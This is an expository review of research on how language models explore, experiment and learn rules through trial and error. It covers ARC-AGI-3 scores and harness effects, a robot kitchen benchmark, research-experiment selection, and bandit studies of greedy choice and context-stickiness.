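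ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of these two models playing the public games. Staff used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy, then checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by step 6 that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never realised that it should rotate the container before dipping it to copy a target picture in the corner.

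The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, and in other runs, models applied rules from Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. The models then used their actions to test moves that made sense only in those older games. Misleading names had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B in the bandit tests.

Winning a level did not always help with the next one. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing, the model kept this theory and never recovered.

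ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others and never made a plan from it. GPT-4 had likewise settled too early or not at all in the five-arm test, depending on the prompt. (GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so its replays come from a separate mode that encouraged it to explain itself. Its behaviour in the scored runs may have been somewhat different.)

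Scores then rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. The last column below gives each model's best listed score. For the newer models, that score comes from a different *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

| Model | 2026 date | Standard harness | Best listed score |
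|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the best scores for the October and November models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the competition results of 4 December, gives their scores in the standard harness.

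According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra in its better harness used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a private shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

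Smaller models have mostly not caught up. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, both from October. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, though it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test that gives the model all its examples at the start. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and still do poorly when it has to produce the examples itself.

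### What the harness changes

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games, with the same weights but in two different harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

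OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder reported that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each action. According to the technology site Noqta, the harness also deleted the oldest material once a conversation passed about 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a single frame takes 4,096 characters, so about forty frames would fit. The results of the player's earliest experiments would be deleted first.

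When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output per game. It also finished all six levels of the container-and-paint game that Opus 4.7 had failed in the spring.

Forgetting can easily look like poor exploration. A player who forgets a test result has to repeat the test, and repeats lower the score sharply because it squares the ratio of actions. A player who remembers moving a purple block but not why may draw no conclusion from the result. In either case, the replay would show aimless or repetitive moves, and a tester might conclude that the model doesn't know how to experiment.

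The results at different reasoning settings support this reading. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the provider adapter at every setting, even with reasoning set to "none". In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Testing with the adapter also cost less at every setting, presumably because the model did not have to work everything out again. At "high" effort, the full test cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $41,000 without it.

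Still, the hidden reasoning contains plans and half-finished theories as well as the results of past trials, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% doesn't measure exploration alone. It does show that GPT-6 Astra could find the right experiments, because the adapter gives the model no information about a game beyond what its own actions have revealed.

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. This reached 99% in July with models that scored below 10% on the official test. But the 99% was on the public games, and the team reran games that went badly with a stronger model and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system raised Claude Opus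 5's score from 30% to 100%.

A harness that helps on some games may not help on others. In early tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Its builders had seen only three of the public games when they designed it.

The competition entries had to run offline on modest hardware, so their harnesses show what helps a weaker model. ARC Prize describes an entry from June that tracked which objects never responded to clicks and stopped clicking on them for the rest of the level. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model that tests ideas with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. In both systems, the model or its software records failed experiments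 to avoid repeating them.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tested what agents knew about an environment after working in it. It found that they lacked knowledge mainly because they had not explored, rather than because they failed to retrieve what they had seen. The agents had to complete a task in as few steps as possible, so they had little reason to explore. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, players must learn something about the rules to get past the early levels.

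### Searching a kitchen

A month after GPT-6 Astra's result, *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test on which the same model failed more than three quarters of the time. The model controls a simulated robot with one arm and a wheeled base in a kitchen. It gets images from three cameras and can make up to 200 decisions. The instructions state the goal in plain language but leave out a fact the model needs, which it has to find by acting.

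In three of the ten tasks, the robot searches for objects, once in the dark with a lantern. In another three, it inspects objects, for example by turning cubes to see all their faces. In the other four, it has to run small experiments, such as weighing parcels against each other to find the odd one, or placing a ball on a wobbly stand to see which way it rolls. The model makes the robot press a button to signal that the task is finished. The first press ends the episode, which counts as a failure if even one object is misplaced.

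Each model played the same 500 episodes, 50 per task:

| Model | All ten tasks | Without Puzzle Box |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Puzzle Box was by far the easiest task, and no model completed a single search in the dark.

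To check whether clumsiness explained the models' low scores, Liu and colleagues tested individual skills, such as opening a drawer or turning a cube, and supplied the missing information. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of these tests, Opus 5.5 in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%. These figures alone don't rule out clumsiness. If a task needs six such steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success and no second attempts, the robot will complete all six only 26% of the time, which is close to the best overall result.

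The stronger evidence comes from the failed episodes. Liu and colleagues took every requirement that the robot had not met and used fixed rules to trace it back to the first mistake that the robot never repaired. These are the shares for the three models they analysed:

| First unrepaired mistake | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never obtained the evidence | 39% | 38% | 41% |
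| Saw the evidence but decided wrongly | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Failed to carry out the right action | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Disturbed something else and didn't fix it | 13% | 7% | 12% |

In the first row, the most common case is a drawer, box or cover that the robot never opened, although the model had nearly always seen it, often in five or more camera images. The models also acted before they had enough evidence. When a model chose the wrong parcel as the odd one, it had usually (71% to 84% of the time) packed that parcel before the weighings could show whether it was odd.

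Liu and colleagues conclude that most failures come from exploration that stops too early, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. Missing evidence is the largest category, but it accounts for about two fifths of failures, and some of those happened because the model ran out of decisions while still working. The second row also includes cases where the evidence appeared in a camera image and the model may not have noticed it. Clumsiness is clearly a smaller problem, since failed actions account for only about a fifth of failures. The models were also better at opening drawers in the full tasks than in the separate skill tests, perhaps because they had got used to the controls by then.

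The harness doesn't explain the failures either, at least not in the way it did for ARC-AGI-3. The robot software kept the full text of each episode, including the model's earlier reasoning, and removed only older images. GPT-6 Astra ran at medium reasoning effort. At that setting, it scores 98.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter.

### The covered puzzle box

One of the tasks, Puzzle Box, also provides a controlled experiment. A chain of sliding bolts locks the lid, and each bolt moves only when nothing blocks it. Normally the model can see which bolt blocks which and plan the order. In some episodes a cover hides this, so the model has to pull bolts and watch what moves. The robot needs the same physical skills either way.

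| Model | Locks visible | Locks covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 35% |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 looked equally good when the locks were visible. When the locks were covered, Astra still opened the box but took an average of 120 decisions instead of 85. In about half of its failures, Opus 5.5 pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

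A test that used only visible locks would not have shown this difference. The result also fits Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, whose games, like the covered box, have fixed rules and immediate feedback. Astra's failures elsewhere in RoboQuest therefore can't come from a general inability to learn by trial and error.

### When exploring does damage

In ARC-AGI-3, a bad experiment usually wastes only a few actions, and people taking the test could restart a level at any time. In the kitchen, some mistakes are permanent. A cube dropped in a sorting bin stays there, ink on the final board doesn't come off, and a key token shut inside the wrong compartment is lost.

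The Marked Mugs task shows how this can happen. Each mug contains two small balls and has a label underneath showing where the mug should go. To read the label, the robot has to tilt or lift the mug, which spills the balls. The scene includes an empty bowl that could catch them, but the three models used it in only 2 to 8 of 50 episodes. Across this task and the wobbly stand, only a third of the displaced balls were back in place at the end. Another 30% had fallen on the floor, where the robot couldn't recover them, and 24% lay on the counter, and the model never tried to put them back.

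Suppose that reading a mug's label has a 10% chance of losing a ball for good, and that one lost ball fails the episode. Reading all five mugs' labels then has a 41% chance of failing the episode, but a model that reads no labels has to guess where all the mugs go. It is better to make the experiment safer, for instance by emptying each mug into the bowl before turning it over. The usual bandit algorithms don't help with this, because they assume that trials leave the arms unchanged.

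### Choosing research experiments

AI research is also a form of exploration, because a researcher has limited computing time, many ideas to try, and results that vary from run to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding model (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs it and reports the results, and the first model decides what to try next. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

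Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best of at least two human experts per problem, who worked through the same coding model with the same limits. If the expert needs the full 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, then, it needed less than half the best expert's computing time to reach the same score, and it was probably at least somewhat faster than that expert, since the whole interval is above 1.

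Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs made progress after 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 tended to keep their first working solution and only adjust its settings, which is similar to settling on one arm too early in a bandit task.

But the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The best experts first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines the chance elements of a training run). It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

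An automated review of 540 of the models' submissions found none with a newly invented component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this finding may not be a sign of limited exploration. Most of the better solutions from both groups combined known methods.

### Why one trial is sometimes enough

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If pressing a key moves a block left, the player knows after one press that it will always do so in that state. A good experiment can permanently rule out several theories, so a model that remembers its results and reasons well can learn the rules in very few moves. The best models of late 2026 are good at both remembering and reasoning.

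Noise makes the same habits risky. Suppose a change to a training recipe raises the true score by half a point, but scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of about one point. After a single run with the change and a single run without it, the better recipe will look worse 36% of the time. The researcher needs about 22 runs of each to get that below 5%. Someone who tries twenty changes that have no effect, runs each once and keeps the best result will, on average, see a false improvement of nearly two points.

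Repeating a trial can be a mistake or good practice. Pulling a blocked bolt for the third time teaches nothing if no other bolt has moved, while a third pull on a slot machine is sensible. But when a robot pulls a bolt and it doesn't move, the bolt may be blocked or the gripper may have slipped. A second pull can therefore be reasonable even though the lock itself is deterministic.

ARC-AGI-3 and RoboQuest also differ in whether the model decides when to stop. An ARC-AGI-3 level ends when the player has won, so a model cannot wrongly declare that it has finished. In RoboQuest, the model has to judge whether it has opened enough drawers. GPT-6 Astra almost always pressed the button in the end, but only 27% of its submissions were correct. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore not evidence that a model can judge when it has explored enough.

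TasteVal lies between these two, because the model normally gets a score after each experiment but has to decide how far to trust it. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that withheld the scores and any description of how the final scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. In this version, the model built its own test sets, often from public data it guessed would resemble the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data instead, and its own scores were often a poor guide to the real ones.

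## Finding out why a model explores too little

A low score on an exploration test doesn't show whether a model lacks information about which options it has barely tried or has that information and ignores it. Finding the cause takes further experiments. Supplying the information is necessary in the first case but will probably achieve little in the second.

### Checking that exploration is at fault

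A model can also get a low score by choosing badly among the options it has tried, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Karim and Keon's protein test. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) splits regret into loss from poor exploration and from poor use of what the model found. In one test, Mistral Large had a regret of 0.33, of which only 0.07 came from poor exploration.

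In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a task with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, then names the biased button and is scored only on that answer. To evaluate the presses separately, the researchers replaced each player's answer with the one that the player's evidence best supported. The resulting improvement in score measures how much the player lost by drawing the wrong conclusion. The remaining gap from an ideal player's score measures how much the player lost by pressing uninformative buttons.

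Human players lost 1.5 percentage points through poor presses and 5.8 through wrong conclusions. Models with extended reasoning lost more through presses (5.1 points) than through conclusions (2.9). On average, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points, but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0.

The best strategy in this task is the greedy one of pressing whichever available button already looks most likely to be the biased one, because a single green result lowers that button's probability of being biased from 25% to about 6%. The models did this less often than people did, so they were not being too greedy. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its presses almost independently of the evidence.

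### Four explanations and their tests

A model that explores too little may not represent its uncertainty. For example, its internal state may record that an arm's average reward is 0.6 without distinguishing an average over two pulls from an average over two hundred. Or the model may represent the difference but choose greedily anyway. It may also try to explore but propose only options that resemble those already in its prompt. Or its training may never have rewarded exploring.

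| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent its uncertainty | Try to read the uncertainty from the network's internal activity, then supply it from outside | Nothing can be read, and exploration improves once the model has the estimate |
| It represents its uncertainty but acts greedily | Have it calculate a score with an exploration bonus for each option, then choose | The scores are right, but the choice ignores them |
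| It means to explore but stays close to its context | Compare its stated plans with how new its choices are, then remove past trials from the prompt | It plans to explore but picks near neighbours, and its choices spread out once the past trials are gone |
| Training never rewarded exploring | Change only the training reward and test again | Exploration appears |

The explanation from training is about where the habit came from, so it can be true alongside any of the others. Some results also fit more than one row. For example, an outside estimate of uncertainty would help a model that has none of its own, but it might also help one that is stuck near its past trials by pointing it to distant options.

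### What the network represents

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B two buttons with noisy rewards. Even when both buttons had the same average reward, the model usually settled on one after a few rounds. Raising the temperature did not change this, even at settings where the model stopped producing usable answers.

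They then recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers pass to one another, before each choice, and sampled 25 answers to see how much they varied. They averaged the activations, giving more weight to those recorded when the answers varied most. When they added the resulting pattern to the network in new runs, the model varied its choices more, and its written reasoning put more emphasis on gathering information. The pattern also worked when they described the task as a different scenario.

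Mixtral therefore had an internal signal of uncertainty that could affect its choices. But it tracks how undecided the model is between actions, which may have little to do with how much evidence the model has. A model could be undecided between two buttons after pressing each a thousand times, or strongly prefer a button it has pressed only once.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements in pairs to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and about 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything. People discovered 42 elements on average within 500 attempts. GPT-4o discovered 35, Llama 3.1 70B 25, and Llama 3.1 8B 9. The early reasoning model o1 discovered 177, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to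 the human level.

A player can choose elements it has seldom used, which reduces its uncertainty, or elements that are likely to open up many further combinations. Pan and colleagues call the second quality *empowerment*. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. People considered both uncertainty and empowerment. Most of the models relied on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. So the weaker models did try neglected elements but were bad at picking the promising ones.

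To find out why, they searched the layers of Llama 3.1 70B for the internal features that best matched each quantity. The match was closest at layer 2 for uncertainty (correlation 0.73), layer 1 for the model's eventual choices, and layer 72 of 80 for empowerment (correlation 0.55). They conclude that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment, which they call thinking too fast.

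The layer numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Pan and colleagues calculate an element's uncertainty from how often the player has used it, so the feature at layer 2 may only track how often a word appears in the prompt. A feature that predicts the choice at layer 1 also doesn't show that the choice is final there, because later layers can still change the output. An intervention in the same study suggests that they do, since switching off the empowerment feature made the model rely on empowerment even less. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so that result is hard to interpret. Turning the features up or down did not improve play, and neither did a prompt telling GPT-4o to reason step by step and avoid repeating itself.

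A network's activations may also contain more accurate information than the model's answers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card or strategy. They trained *probes*, simple formulas that predict the hidden fact from the network's activations. In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked for that fact. Acting optimally on the probe's estimates would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

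Because a probe is trained on the correct answers, it could be working out the hidden fact by itself. To check this, the researchers trained similar formulas on the raw record of each game, and these did little better than chance for two of the three hidden facts in the repeated games. Yet the models did not consistently earn more when the probe's estimates were written into the prompt, so they had the information but failed to use it. These games test the use of knowledge more than exploration, though, so they support the greedy explanation only indirectly.

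### Calculating the right score and ignoring it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's open model Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main task, the model chose among 10 or 20 coloured buttons in each of 50 rounds.

With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 4 of them on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 2.5. With twenty buttons, even the larger models tried only 9. The models did nearly all of this exploring in the first ten rounds and then kept choosing the best button they had found. The wording mattered too. When numbers replaced the coloured buttons, the 27B model tried almost nine options out of ten. (Austin and colleagues likewise found that informative labels reduce exploration.)

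The smallest model also repeated whatever appeared most often in its prompt. Schmied and colleagues tested this by writing a short history of random choices and repeating its last entry up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, even though the history contained a better one. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time, but still explored little because it tended to choose the button with the best rewards so far.

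Their best-known result comes from testing whether a model follows a rule it can state. They told the 27B model to write down the UCB rule, calculate each button's score, and act on the scores. In 87% of decisions, the button with the highest calculated score was the correct one. In those decisions, however, the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and the UCB action only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, and an appendix gives 89% instead of 87%.) Researchers call this mismatch the *knowing-doing gap*.

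An action counts as greedy here if it has the highest score among the buttons already tried but not the highest score overall. UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, so a greedy error can happen only while some button is still untried. The gap therefore consists mostly of failures to press new buttons. The 87% is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of those decisions required only identifying a button that had never been pressed.

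In one answer that the paper prints in full, Gemma correctly gives the untried buttons infinite scores and writes, "We'll explore these later". It then calls green's score the highest, although it is about 1.47, and presses green. So the model calculated the right numbers but misapplied the rule in its reasoning, before it acted.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) offers another reason why a model may not act on what it knows. The model may work out the right probability for each action and still be unable to choose at random with those probabilities. That could well prevent it from carrying out Thompson sampling, but it can't explain the Gemma result, because UCB involves no randomness and pressing any untried button would have been correct.

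Other models may fail at an earlier step. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test with three arms, in which the small model Qwen2.5-7B identified the right arm in only 13.7% of decisions and acted on 41.6% of those correct identifications. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the model probably often failed to produce usable scores. Making such a model always act on its correct identifications would help very little.

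### Choosing close to what is already in the prompt

The largest study of the third explanation is *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, by Akke, Yang and colleagues (September 2026). They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven existing datasets: two on proteins, two on chemical reactions, and one each on short peptides, molecules for solar cells, and metal catalysts. The datasets range from 301 to about 159,000 candidates. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed 3 to 10 experiments and then received the results.

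The prompts varied in how much they let the model draw on what it had learned in training. One gave the real chemical names and properties. Another kept most of the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand 1". The last removed the chemistry and presented the options as arbitrary words, such as kinds of cars and trees.

Prior knowledge helped a little on average, roughly as much as one extra round of experiments, though the true benefit could be zero. Sometimes it did harm, as in one reaction where the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 included it in 48.5% of its proposals when the names were hidden but in only 5.6% when they were visible, because it tended to propose the well-known X-Phos instead. Across all seven sets, no version of the models beat ordinary statistical search methods on average.

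#### Two tests of belief

A model might search badly because it relies too heavily on what it learned in training, or because it gives too much weight to a few new results. To distinguish these, Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read each reasoning trace a model wrote and estimate the probability that model assigned to each value, such as each solvent, being part of the best recipe. They then applied two tests, both based on one fact about rational belief.

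If a rational agent expected its belief to rise tomorrow, it would already have raised it today. Its next change in belief must therefore average zero, whatever its present belief is. The *martingale score* tests this by measuring the slope of the relationship between an agent's present belief and its next change in belief. A rational agent would score zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, because the agent had changed its beliefs too much. A positive slope means that beliefs keep moving in the direction they already lean, because the agent held on to its first opinion for too long.

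The other test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. If *πₜ* is the list of probabilities after round *t*, the uncertainty is one minus the sum of their squares. It is zero when one option has probability 1. The excess movement over *T* rounds is

$$Z=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\rVert^2-\big(u_0-u_T\big),\qquad u_t=1-\sum_v \pi_{t,v}^2$$

For a rational agent, the two parts are equal on average. Its expected next belief is its current belief, so the expected squared change in belief each round equals the expected fall in *u*.

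For example, a learner comparing two solvents starts by giving each a 50% chance of being the better one. One experiment favours solvent A and justifies an 80% belief that A is better, and a second experiment settles the question. Over many such cases, A turns out to be better 80% of the time.

| Learner | Belief in A after one experiment | Average total movement | Uncertainty removed | Excess movement | Average next change |
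|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-reacting | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.50 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Stubborn | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 | +0.20 |

Estimating beliefs from text introduces errors, and random errors make even a rational agent appear to over-react. If GPT-5-mini's estimate of a belief is too high in one round, its next estimate will probably be lower. Akke and colleagues corrected both tests for this. With a simulated rational agent, the martingale score was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after.

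After the correction, all five models overreacted to new data with all three kinds of prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. This counts against the idea that the models rely too heavily on what they learned in training.

The size of the effect remains uncertain because the correction assumes that the reading errors average out. If GPT-5-mini systematically exaggerated the models' confidence, a reasonable belief of 80% would be recorded as 95%, and the learner would be placed in the wrong row of the table. Akke and colleagues found the recorded beliefs overconfident but could not tell whether the models or GPT-5-mini caused this. They also found overconfidence when they inferred beliefs from the proposed experiments, but a model that concentrates on its current favourites would look overconfident by that measure anyway.

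#### New values, familiar recipes

Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning traces. The models also acted on these plans, at least in a limited sense. When a model proposed exploring one or more values in its trace, the next batch included at least one of them 94% of the time.

The models' experiments were still close to old ones. For example, a recipe in one of the reactions specifies a base, ligand, solvent, temperature and concentration. A model can take the best recipe so far and swap in an untested ligand. It has then tried something new, as planned, but changed only one of the five parts. By this measure, the reasoning models stayed closer to their past experiments than every statistical method except one that deliberately makes small changes to the best recipe. They also avoided the candidates that a separate statistical model rated as most uncertain, and did so more strongly than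 a greedy statistical method. Switching reasoning on made the models stay even closer to their past experiments.

Akke and colleagues call this *context-stickiness* and tested several remedies. In one, they told the model in the prompt to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty. This made the models avoid uncertain candidates slightly less, but all three measures of how new their choices were stayed essentially the same.

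Another remedy was a tool that ran the statistical model and suggested candidates, with an option the language model could turn on to take uncertainty into account. With the tool, the models moved about halfway towards the uncertainty-seeking statistical methods. The strength of their stated plans to explore now also correlated weakly with how new their choices were. But their experiments were still only as new as those of a greedy statistical method, and their scores did not reliably improve.

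The most effective remedy was to remove the list of past experiments from the prompt and leave only the tool. The models then chose uncertain candidates about as readily as Thompson sampling does. In this version Akke and colleagues also switched off the tool's filters, which let a model exclude candidates, so they tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Removing the list accounted for nearly all of the effect.

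This shows that listing past results in the prompt pulls the models' choices towards those results, but not that the models can explore well without the list. Once the list was removed, the tool was the only source of information about past results, so the models' choices were bound to look more like the tool's. The extra exploration also didn't clearly improve scores. It may help only on problems that reward a wide search, but seven datasets are too few to tell.

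### What training rewards

Both main stages of training could make a model greedy or sticky.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next words of texts that people wrote. Suppose a doctor's note describes a patient and ends with a prescription for drug A. The doctor chose A because drug B had failed with several earlier patients, but the note doesn't mention them. The model learns to predict drug A after such a description without seeing the evidence that justified the choice. Many written decisions are like this, because people often explore before they write. A model that imitates them in an unfamiliar situation will sound just as sure, even though it hasn't tried any of the options.

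Repetition can mislead a model in the same way. Someone who presses one button ten times in a row usually does so because it gives good rewards. A model that learns only to continue records of such choices may keep pressing the button even when the rewards are poor. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the 2B model picked up its habit this way, and point out that other systems trained by imitation have it too.

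Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, could correct these habits, depending on what is rewarded. Suppose a familiar method solves a task 60% of the time, while a new method has a 30% chance of always working and otherwise never works. If the model gets one attempt, it should use the familiar method. If it gets ten attempts and can remember the results, it should try the new method first. With probability 0.3 it then succeeds all ten times, and with probability 0.7 it fails once and uses the familiar method for the other nine attempts. This gives an average of 6.8 successes, compared with 6 from using only the familiar method. Trying the new method first gives a higher average whenever the model has at least four attempts.

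Training that scores each attempt separately never rewards this. A failed experiment costs the model its reward, and the next attempt starts without any memory of it. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point about GRPO, a widely used training method in which an attempt passes on nothing except a number for its reward. In one of its examples, the model has to turn on a red light bulb but must find the bulb first. If no attempt finds it, every attempt fails equally and the model has nothing to learn from. Rewards for quickly finishing a single attempt would also fit the premature stopping in RoboQuest. (Reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour less varied as well.)

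Exploration within an attempt can still earn a reward if the task is impossible without it. So if this explanation is right, models should explore best in the kinds of task that required exploration during training.

Schmied and colleagues tested part of it by training the two smaller Gemma models on bandit problems, rewarding them for their results over 50 rounds. Regret fell for both. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, after falling early in training. The model also became less likely to choose a button just because the prompt repeated it. With up to ten repetitions, its choices of the repeated button fell from 70% to 35%, but with many repetitions they stayed high. When trained without written reasoning, the model barely matched the untrained model that used it.

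When training included a bonus of 1 point for each new button the model tried, it tried about 70% of the buttons, compared with 50% after ordinary training. The largest improvement came from forcing the model to try every button once at the start. The 27B model then did nearly as well as UCB, so it could choose well among buttons once it had some information about all of them.

They describe reinforcement learning as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. However, they measured that gap on the 27B model, and the results they report after training are for the smaller models. Those results cover regret, the number of buttons tried and the tendency to repeat. Training lowered regret, but this doesn't show that a trained model follows its own calculations more faithfully.

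Successful training also doesn't prove what caused the original problem, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Researchers would get stronger evidence by training copies of one pretrained model, varying only how much the training rewards exploration, and testing the copies on unfamiliar tasks. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that even models trained specifically on bandit problems often raised their average reward by exploiting more, which made them somewhat less reliable in longer runs.

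Some evidence suggests that training data also matter outside bandit problems. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions in the computer environments where models were working. On one set of tasks, the models came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. Training data, the available tools and the amount of computation all affected this.

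### Where the studies disagree

Schmied and colleagues found that a Gemma model calculated the right answer but didn't act on it. Akke and colleagues say that their models act on their plans to explore and lack only the ability to explore well. Part of this conflict arises because the two studies measured different things. "Knowing" meant calculating the correct scores in the Gemma test, but stating a plan to explore in the chemistry test by Akke and colleagues. Gemma's printed answer put off exploring until later, and its action matched that plan, so it would show no gap between knowing and acting by the chemistry study's standard.

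The tasks also differ in how hard it is to choose what to explore. A model with ten buttons can explore by naming one it has never pressed, but when almost all of 159,000 proteins are untested, wanting to explore doesn't help it choose an informative one. This could also explain why an instruction to explore helped Qwen3-32B so much with three arms, while a similar instruction did little for the models searching for chemical recipes.

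The five chemistry models are much more recent than the Gemma models, which date from 2024, but newer models do not seem to have simply overcome the gap. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found a similar gap in recent models, including GPT-5.4, which was also in the chemistry study. Each model managed a company's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier, came and went. All four models correctly named 84% to 88% of these problems, usually within a week, yet two of them had higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that did not use any of the warning signs.

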